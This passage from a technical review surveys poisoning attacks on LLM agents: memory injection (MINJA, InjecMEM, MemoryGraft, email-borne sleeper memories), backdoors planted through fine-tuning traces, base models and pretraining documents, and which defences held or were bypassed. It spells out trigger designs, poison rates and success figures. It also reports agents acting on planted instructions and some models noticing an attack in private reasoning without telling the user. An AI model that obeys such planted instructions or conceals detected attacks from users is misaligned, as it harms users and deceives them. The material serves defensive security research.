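MINJA works only if the agent uses what it learned from one user when it serves another. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that many agent designs meet it, since a common pool of past cases gives the agent more examples. Dash and colleagues consider it a stronger assumption than their own and exclude memory shared between users from their study.

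Dong and colleagues misread ChatGPT's setting for improving the model when they cite it as a commercial example of users sharing saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the company may use memories to improve its models, but this training use does not insert one person's saved notes into another person's prompt. For agents with separate memories, the researchers suggest hijacking the victim's account, but an attacker who can do that is no longer an ordinary user.

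GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, does share memory between users. It saves facts about a code repository, such as a naming convention, for everyone who uses its memory feature there. GitHub (2026) explains that each new session starts with the repository's most recent memories in the prompt. Under that design, a malicious memory would only have to be recent to enter a victim's prompt, even if it did not resemble the victim's request.

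Copilot also has restrictions that MINJA's targets lacked. According to GitHub's documentation, only the actions of users with write access to a repository can create these facts. A stranger therefore cannot plant one by querying Copilot, although a malicious colleague might. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation before using the fact. Copilot applies personal preferences only to the user who created them.

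GitHub tested the citation check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories. This is encouraging, but these memories were easy to disprove. A contributor could instead cite real code that appears to support a harmful convention, which would be harder for the agents to catch.

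OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sets its trust boundary around a whole installation, called a gateway. According to the documentation, everyone with operator access to a gateway is trusted, and anyone who hosts several organisations should give each one its own. If hosts follow this advice, one customer can't poison another's memory through a shared gateway, but colleagues who use the same gateway aren't isolated from each other.

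Teams can also share an agent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that remember what they have learned and answer colleagues in Slack. Such an agent would meet the assumption if what it learned from one colleague affected its work for another.

The closest match to MINJA's target is an in-house agent that saves completed cases to a memory that everyone in a department shares and can add to. The attacker would be an employee or someone using an employee's login. A public customer-service agent with one memory for all customers would be much more exposed.

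### What the agent agrees to save

The attack also depends on the agent saving the malicious record. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every interaction, because their users often can't judge whether an answer is right. RAP saved only the requests that the user judged it had carried out correctly. This gives little protection when the user is the attacker, because they can approve their own malicious purchase.

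Dash and colleagues report that agents typically don't validate what the model decides to save before writing it to memory. Some memory systems select and rewrite what they save, which could remove the bridging steps but might also preserve the false claim as a fact. *MemPoison* reports success rates of up to 95% for an attack designed to survive such selection, so selection alone does not make a shared memory safe.

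### A re-test with honest records in memory

The malicious records also have to be retrieved ahead of honest ones. In the original tests, honest users' requests never mentioned the victim term, so no honest records competed directly with the malicious ones. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some honest records do mention it, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*.

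They attacked a health-records agent with one pair of patients and 50 different indication prompts. The attacker sent two requests before the victim's question, and the agent retrieved up to three records. In one condition the memory started empty. In the other it held six honest records, two of them about the victim:

| Model | Starting memory | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
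| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six honest records | 27% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Empty | 100% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six honest records | Almost 100% | 0% |

Six records almost stopped the attack. The two models' injection rates seem to measure different things. The researchers attribute the drop for GPT-4o-mini to malicious records not reaching the prompt, but they say the Llama agent accepted the records into memory and then didn't follow them.

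Attacks succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more records. With four malicious requests instead of two, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 6% when the agent retrieved three records, 20% with five and 38% with ten. The corresponding rates against Llama were 0%, 13% and 27%.

With six honest records and four malicious ones in memory, the GPT-4o-mini agent probably put all ten into the prompt at the highest setting. Every malicious record would then have reached the model, yet the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory held no honest records. Honest records therefore seem to protect the agent by giving the model better examples to copy when both kinds are in the prompt, and they may also push malicious records out of it.

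Dong and colleagues had found a weaker version of this effect. On three pairs of patients, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of honest requests rose from 25 to 100. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% for drugs and barely changed for shopping. They suggest that malicious records are harder to retrieve among questions about patients because those questions are short and similarly worded. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence with provable guarantees, derives a formal bound for this dilution.

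Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. But the difficulty depends less on the total number of records than on how many legitimate ones closely match the victim's question. An attack may be much harder if staff have asked about the patient many times. A patient admitted this morning has no records yet, so an attacker who acts early would have fewer legitimate records to compete with.

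The re-test also used a much weaker attack. Its attacker sent two to four requests, compared with 75 in the original, and stopped before the last stage of shortening, so every malicious record still contained part of the indication prompt. The test question did not contain that prompt. Dong and colleagues ranked records using embeddings, but the re-test's agent used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which heavily penalises the leftover text.

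The number of trials is unclear too. The figures for GPT-4o-mini with honest records, 6.67% and 26.67%, match one and four successes out of 15, although the study describes 50 indication prompts. The fall from 62% is too large to be chance even with 15 trials. The re-test is good evidence that MINJA's high success rates depend on a memory with few honest records about the victim, but weaker evidence that the full attack would fail against a busier system.

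The researchers also tried checking records before the agent saved them, using a trust score based partly on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 candidate records, including honest ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave each a perfect score, but 54 of the 82 were malicious. The model had judged how convincing the records were. For future work, the researchers propose checking the records' claims against the patient database, which would test whether they are true.

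### Two attacks that need only one input

InjecMEM and MemoryGraft both reduce the attacker's work to a single input, but each requires something that MINJA does not.

In *InjecMEM*, an early version of which appeared in 2025, the attacker sends one message with two parts. The first is full of vocabulary from a chosen topic, such as health, so that the agent retrieves the saved message when someone asks about that topic. The second is a short string that makes the model give a chosen reply wherever the string appears in a long prompt. The attacker needs white-box access to the model to find that string.

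| Memory system | Retrieval success | Attack success after retrieval | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Unlike AgentPoison's rates, these are consistent with each other: the 46.5% retrieval rate multiplied by the 76.6% attack success rate after retrieval gives the 35.6% end-to-end success rate. The 46.5% matches the average of three measurements: 61.4% for the first request on the topic, 42.6% over the first ten and 35.4% over the first 50. If attack success after retrieval stayed the same, end-to-end success would fall from about 47% on the first request to 27% over the first 50, as newer records on the topic compete with the planted one for retrieval.

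The attacker also has to know roughly which model the agent uses. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 worked 75.6% of the time on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Optimising on two sizes at once raised success on the 14-billion-parameter version to 64.2%. A string optimised jointly for Qwen and Mistral failed completely on Llama.

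*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) poisons an agent's memory through a document, such as a project's README file. The target is DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent run with GPT-4o. The agent reads the document and runs the code inside it, which builds a memory of 100 ordinary records and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as past successes. Later users' queries need no trigger, because ordinary analysis tasks resemble the poisoned records.

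Across 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 retrieved records (48%) were malicious, although malicious records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent combined keyword and embedding searches, so a record needed to rank highly in only one of them. The experiment did not count how often the agent then took an unsafe shortcut.

Lin and colleagues rank MemoryGraft as needing less privileged access than MINJA. This makes sense if access is judged by whether the attacker has to query the agent, but MemoryGraft also needs the agent to run code from an untrusted file. Srivastava and He themselves place it closer to a white-box or semi-white-box attack, since the attacker knows which files the agent will read. An attacker whose code the agent runs may have quicker ways to do damage, but records planted in memory remain after someone deletes the file.

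## 2025: how little access training-time poisoning needs

BadAgent assumes an attacker who controls the fine-tuning, and few attackers could control that of a widely used model. But developers build agents largely from material that other people supply. They download base models, scrape text from the web, obtain traces from outside suppliers and record agents using websites. Anyone who can alter some of this material can influence the agent's weights without access to the developer's computers.

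Two studies from October 2025 measured how much training data an attacker would have to alter. One covered the fine-tuning of agents, and the other mostly covered pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from scraped text.

### Poisoned traces and a poisoned base model

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three routes by which a backdoor could reach an agent:

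- The attacker contributes traces to the fine-tuning data.
- The attacker publishes a base model that contains a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- The attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the developer's own data collection records an agent obeying them.

In their main tests, the trigger makes the agent send the user's confidential details, or a description of the task, to the attacker's server. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

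For contributed traces, the developer's clean data consisted of 4,000 samples from the shop or about 45,000 single steps from the web:

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above 0% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

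The paper summarizes its results as a success rate of over 80% with as little as 2% poisoned data. That figure understates the attack on WebArena, where 1% was enough, and overstates it on τ-Bench, where 2% had almost no effect. The success rate rises so steeply between 80 and 100 samples that an attacker could hardly predict whether a small contribution would work. The choice of samples also matters. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that in tests on a small shopping agent, most pairs of poisoned traces failed entirely, while a few combinations succeeded.

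A poisoned agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as a clean one, because it could leak data and still finish the job. When Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to go to the attacker's website instead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which users would quickly notice.

The wording of the trigger also made a large difference. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that read like normal accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Using a larger model gave no protection, since at the same poison rate on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

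The researchers then screened the fine-tuning data with four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned samples on either benchmark. The model that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench data, because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. Sending data to a server can be a legitimate step, and only the user's request shows whether it belongs in the task.

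The base-model route is realistic because companies build agents on other companies' models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. To imitate a malicious supplier, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half the training data for a τ-Bench model and a quarter for a WebArena model, then fine-tuned both on clean data. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena.

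The WebArena result is the stronger evidence because the clean data came from the same source that the attacker poisoned. On τ-Bench, the developer had at most 5,000 clean samples, and only 70 of them came from the airline tasks used in the test. The rest were general examples of tool calls.

A detector called Watch the Weights, which looks for activity linked to the changes fine-tuning made, caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the examples of normal activity used to calibrate the detector, which did not match the agent's real work.

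### A web page that ends up in the weights

Developers often fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on traces from a stronger "teacher". In environment poisoning, an attacker places a prompt injection where the teacher will read it. The teacher follows the injected instructions, the trace enters the dataset, and fine-tuning trains the student to do the same.

In the web experiment, copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored websites in different personas. Another copy inferred a possible goal for each series of steps, and another scored the result so the developer could discard poor examples. Still, 1,242 poisoned samples got through, or 2.3% of the dataset. In the τ-Bench experiment, a compromised tool that looked like a compliance log produced 200 poisoned samples, or 5%.

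| Benchmark | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

At test time the student saw the same injected instructions that the teacher had seen. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning made the student far more likely to follow a particular injection. It doesn't show that a harmless-looking phrase would trigger the same behavior. Some of the increase may reflect general competence, because the WebArena student could do almost nothing before fine-tuning. A student trained on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison, but competence alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 17% to 100%.

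The injected text remains in the recordings, so a filter could detect it. One guardrail model, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any clean ones, but the other three caught at most 6.6%. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 380 samples AprielGuard missed would still be enough for an attack, since 225 had been enough with contributed traces. But 225 was only the point at which success rose above zero, and those samples used a different trigger.

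The attack also depends on how often the teacher model follows injected instructions. A teacher that followed one injection in 200 would have to encounter about 45,000 to produce 225 poisoned samples. Many current models resist injections much better than Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, so a developer who used one of them as the teacher would probably collect fewer poisoned samples from the same websites.

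Environment poisoning is both an inference-time and a training-time attack. An attacker who can write only to a web page or a tool's output uses indirect prompt injection against the teacher at inference time, and the attack then changes the student's weights during training. The data the teacher leaks may be worthless, since its customers may be invented. The harm comes later, to people who use the student, when deleting the page no longer helps.

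Some agents shorten this path by learning from their own work after deployment. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes agents that use records of past tasks to update their weights or their harness, and shows that an attacker can implant backdoors through those records. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), the attacker influences records that the agent's software then condenses into a skill. So the same bad record can become a memory entry, a skill or a change to the weights, depending on how the developer built the agent.

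### 250 documents in corpora of very different sizes

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

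They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

If N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length in tokens and D the number of tokens in the whole corpus, the poisoned share is

share = N × L / D

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The standard runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-token run used half that:

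| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed to poison the same 0.0035% share of the training data for the largest model as in the standard 600-million-parameter run, they would have needed about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1% assumed in earlier work, they would have needed about 155,000.

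The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger was present, with datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so the slow growth in these numbers matters more than their exact values.

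Another test used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German when it saw a trigger. Getting this to work more than 80% of the time took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the smallest dataset, adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

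The agent results from *Malice in Agentland* fall between the two theories. WebArena had about 11 times as much clean data as τ-Bench and required about 4.5 times as many poisoned samples for near-certain success. But the tasks, triggers and kinds of sample also differed, so the comparison doesn't properly test either theory.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

The backdoor that needed only 250 documents made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger made the model's output much less predictable.

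Almost any random output counts as gibberish. A harmful action is harder to produce, because the agent has to write a valid command with the right details, often in a format its pretraining data never contained. The backdoor must also survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish right after pretraining and left agent backdoors to future work.

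A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor planted during pretraining can make an agent run an attacker's script. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that write shell commands. The backdoored agent downloads the script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change it long after the model's release.

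They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's own computers would supply. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Model parameters | Success with file path | Success with rare string |
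|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This measure overstates how often a single use of the agent would produce the command. An agent that produced it in 8% of independent attempts would have a 93% chance of producing it at least once in 32. The measure suits an attacker who can wait, since a deployed agent may encounter the same file path many times a day. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

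The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, gave the 92.7% result, while sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command gave only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a learned response more easily than it can correct a false belief. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out than a transcript of an attack.

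The attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents, however, since a 0.1% share came to about 500,000. In single runs with the rare string and the largest model, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced success from 20.0% to 1.4%, still measured over 32 attempts. The researchers did not try smaller amounts with the file path, which might need fewer documents. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows.

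Even the largest of these agents was weak, matching the reference command exactly in only 11.5% of ordinary tests, about the same as an unpoisoned agent. Attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every configuration, which is worrying, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

### Getting poisoned text into a corpus

These pretraining experiments begin with the poison already in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would get that far. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages and multiplied three probabilities:

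0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The number of pages an attacker would have to try depends on the share of pages with comments, the chance that text extraction keeps the comment, and the chance that the page then passes the filters of an open training dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker could skip them. With only the last two factors, the attacker would need about 6,300 successful comments. Automated posting could produce that many, although moderators and spam filters would remove some. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, however, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so getting 250 comments into a corpus would not repeat their attack.

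Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could make a model favour one company over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference of their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) shifted by 19 percentage points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for commands. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues used 40 handwritten examples for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of different documents.

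### What later training removes

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or with training on human preferences. In chat models, clean data at these stages can appear to remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to implant a backdoor that made models answer harmful questions. Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

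The backdoor came back when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, or about 22 examples, together with 1% of the preference pairs, raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. On the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data needed 2% of the pairs to reach that rate. A developer who tests each dataset separately could conclude that neither is dangerous.

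Results for agents vary much more:

| Study | Clean training after the backdoor | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Reinforcement learning | 99.6% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency*, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 20% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency*, 30 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 8% |
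| Hu and colleagues, file path | Fine-tuning, preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.7% in 32 attempts |

Reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoors in any of these experiments. In the τ-Bench run, the reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared, as in BadAgent's clean-data test. Success on ordinary tasks rose by about ten points, but the backdoor remained.

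Training that directly contradicts the backdoor works better. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German when triggered and taught them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Preference training on harmful questions may have helped Sanderson's chat models for the same reason, since it rewards the refusals that the backdoor suppresses.

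That cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, training on ordinary coding traces without the trigger reduced attack success from 100% to 20% on a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% on a 30-billion-parameter one. Boisvert and colleagues saw no comparable drop. The two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of clean training, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

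An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in one model, adding another, known backdoor erased about 36% of the originals, compared with 56% when the model had just one. But training the model to ignore one of the original triggers removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked, so a defender who finds one trigger may be able to remove most of the other backdoors without finding them.

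## 2026: poisoning memory through a document the agent reads

MINJA's attacker needs an account on the victim's agent, and MemoryGraft's needs the agent to run code from an untrusted file. In 2026 several groups studied an attacker who needs neither and controls only one thing the agent will read, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or tool output. This attacker cannot see or edit the agent's memory and has no contact with the agent when the harm occurs. An ordinary indirect prompt injection needs the same access, but its effect normally ends with the session.

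### An email that changes a stored address

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied an assistant much like the one in the office example. An outsider emails the user, claiming that a colleague has a new address. The assistant processes incoming mail automatically and saves the address. Days later, when the user asks it to write to that colleague, the memory search returns the false address and the message goes to the attacker.

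*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory has no effect until a later conversation. The attack has three stages: the assistant must write the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and let it affect what it says or does.

The attacker can influence these stages only through the wording of one text. Retrieval is the easiest stage to plan for, because anyone attacking an email assistant can guess that its user will ask it to send emails. In both studies, a program can reword the false memory until a public embedder places it close to a set of likely requests. As with AgentPoison, the victim's agent may use a different embedder.

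Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, and tested them on five existing memory systems they had adapted for office work. Each memory already held records of five simulated working days. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL had the lowest rates, 28–63% depending on the model. It saves past actions as examples, which a model is less likely to treat as authoritative than facts.

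An ordinary injection from AgentDojo entered memory about as often but affected later sessions at most 16.7% of the time. It didn't resemble the user's later requests, so the agents seldom retrieved it.

The 98% figure is high mostly because these agents tend to save every interaction. They also ran on small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage of the attack is harder against an assistant that decides what to save.

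### Getting a false memory written

In May 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues tested that first stage on six larger models. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court decisions, computer code, earnings calls and emails. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, for example a brand preference or political opinion that the user did not hold. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files.

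The same wording had to work for every document and every false memory. To find it, the researchers had one model propose wordings and criticise the failures, while a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, served as the victim model. They then chose the candidate that worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not use any of the six target models in this search.

They tested two memory designs. In the first, the assistant's own model saves memories with a tool. In the second, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The table shows how often the false memory was written:

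| Model | Conversation, own tool | Conversation, manager | Actions, own tool | Actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

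With its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory about conversation and nine in ten about actions. Sonnet 4.6 saved most of the false memories about conversation but very few about actions. It saved fewer than GPT-5.5 even though the researchers had chosen the wording for its success on the previous Sonnet.

The models also differed in what they told the user. When Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it often warned the user about the hidden instruction and explained that it would not follow it, in 42% of such cases for conversation and 61% for actions. Such a warning gives the user a reason to distrust the document. The other models usually answered the user's question without mentioning the attack, even when their private reasoning had identified it. When the attack did work on Sonnet 4.6, the model typically said only that it had saved a memory.

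Part of the difference comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 became less vulnerable when the researchers ran it in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to false memories about actions even in more permissive setups, which suggests its training also helps. Some of these setups rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, so they may not match the real products exactly.

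A separate manager usually lowered the success rate because the assistant must repeat the false claim in its reply and the manager must then decide to keep it. Swapping only the manager's model changed the overall rate by a factor of 2.6.

The researchers suggest that the rates are lower for actions because such memories are harder to plant, which fits with safety training that makes models less likely to follow instructions to send data elsewhere. But they developed the attack entirely on false memories about conversation, so an attacker who developed it on actions might do better.

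### Related and unrelated requests

The later stages took place in new sessions, without the document. Pulipaka and colleagues ran them separately from the writing tests, with the same number of cases for each model, because Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few false memories about actions to give reliable results. A small model chose which memories to put in the prompt. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory and half were not:

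| False memory and later request | | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, related | Retrieved | 92% | 91% | 90–95% |
| | Used once retrieved | 54% | 69% | 42–85% |
| Conversation, unrelated | Retrieved | 6% | 6% | 3–8% |
| | Used once retrieved | 0% | 2% | 0–6% |
| Actions, related | Retrieved | 96% | 94% | 94–98% |
| | Used once retrieved | 79% | 60% | 60–89% |
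| Actions, unrelated | Retrieved | 13% | 14% | 13–18% |
| | Used once retrieved | 13% | 6% | 6–17% |

The 60–89% in the paper's abstract is the share of cases in which an agent acted on a memory it had already retrieved. The introduction mistakenly calls it a retrieval rate.

Sonnet 4.6's advantage is almost entirely in the writing stage. Once a false preference was in its prompt, it followed that preference more often than GPT-5.5 did. A likely reason is that the text no longer appears inside a suspicious document. It looks like something the user once told the assistant, which the assistant is supposed to remember and follow.

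The rates for conversation count any influence that another model detected. Counting only strong influence reduces GPT-5.5's rate on related requests from 54% to 37%. Some of this apparent influence may be coincidence. An assistant might recommend a popular brand of mixer even without a memory that the user likes it.

Unrelated requests are safer only if the retrieval method leaves out irrelevant memories. When the researchers replaced the small model with an embedding search that returned the best five of 40–60 memories, the agents retrieved false memories about actions for 98–99% of unrelated requests. Notes on how to carry out a task apparently resemble almost any request to carry one out. Assistants that load every memory into the prompt have no retrieval stage that could block the attack.

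Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the whole attack, with the small model choosing memories, succeeds 41.0–73.9% of the time for conversation and 3.0–66.0% of the time for actions when the later request is related. The 3.0% is presumably for Sonnet 4.6, which seldom wrote such memories. When the request is unrelated, the rates are at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions.

### Live products and hardened prompts

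The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25. All of these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results don't show how often each product saves false memories in general. The check covered only the writing stage, but it is good evidence that the laboratory setups were close enough to the real products for successful attacks to carry over.

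An obvious remedy is to tell the assistant not to save memories on a document's say-so. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simple instruction to this effect and a longer one that a program had refined against attacks. They also tried marking document text as untrusted, alone and together with the simple instruction. They then repeated the search for an attack with each defence switched on. The table shows how often the models, using their own memory tool, wrote false memories about conversation under the original attack and then under the adapted one:

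| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 94.6%, 90.4% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 86.6%, 98.8% | 89.4%, 96.6% |
| Refined instruction | 1.2%, 15.2% | 0%, 0% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% |
| Marking | 4.6%, 4.8% | 0%, 0% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% |
| Marking and simple instruction | 1.8%, 2.6% | 0%, 0% | 3.4%, 3.0% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The refined instruction blocked the original attack almost perfectly, but the adapted attack succeeded ten times as often on Kimi K2.6. Marking held up much better on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 but barely protected DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a developer can't choose a defence based on its results on a different model. Neither the simple nor the refined instruction stopped the assistants from saving what users directly asked them to remember.

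The adapted attack often did worse than the original. The researchers had adapted it against GLM-4.7-Flash, not the models in the table, so the changes did not always transfer. An attack adapted against Claude itself might do better, so Sonnet 4.6's zeros are weaker evidence of robustness than they look.

### Why HERMES was easier to poison than OpenClaw

In June 2026 Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with default settings. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and running code. Together, the attacks use all four write channels that the researchers distinguish.

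"Written" in this table is the share of attacks that put the malicious content into memory, and "used" is the share of those memories that later affected the agent:

| Attack | Write channel | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, used | HERMES, written | HERMES, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Order that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | Explicit instruction | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
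| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task with a harmful step, saved as a skill | Saved procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

OpenClaw does not automatically turn completed tasks into skills, so the sixth attack does not apply to it. With the two stages combined and the results averaged over the attacks, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw affected a later session, compared with 43% on HERMES.

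Dash and colleagues trace the gap to two design choices. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily reach. These choices matter most for plausible false facts, which contain no instruction to save anything. OpenClaw saved 8% of them and HERMES saved 65%.

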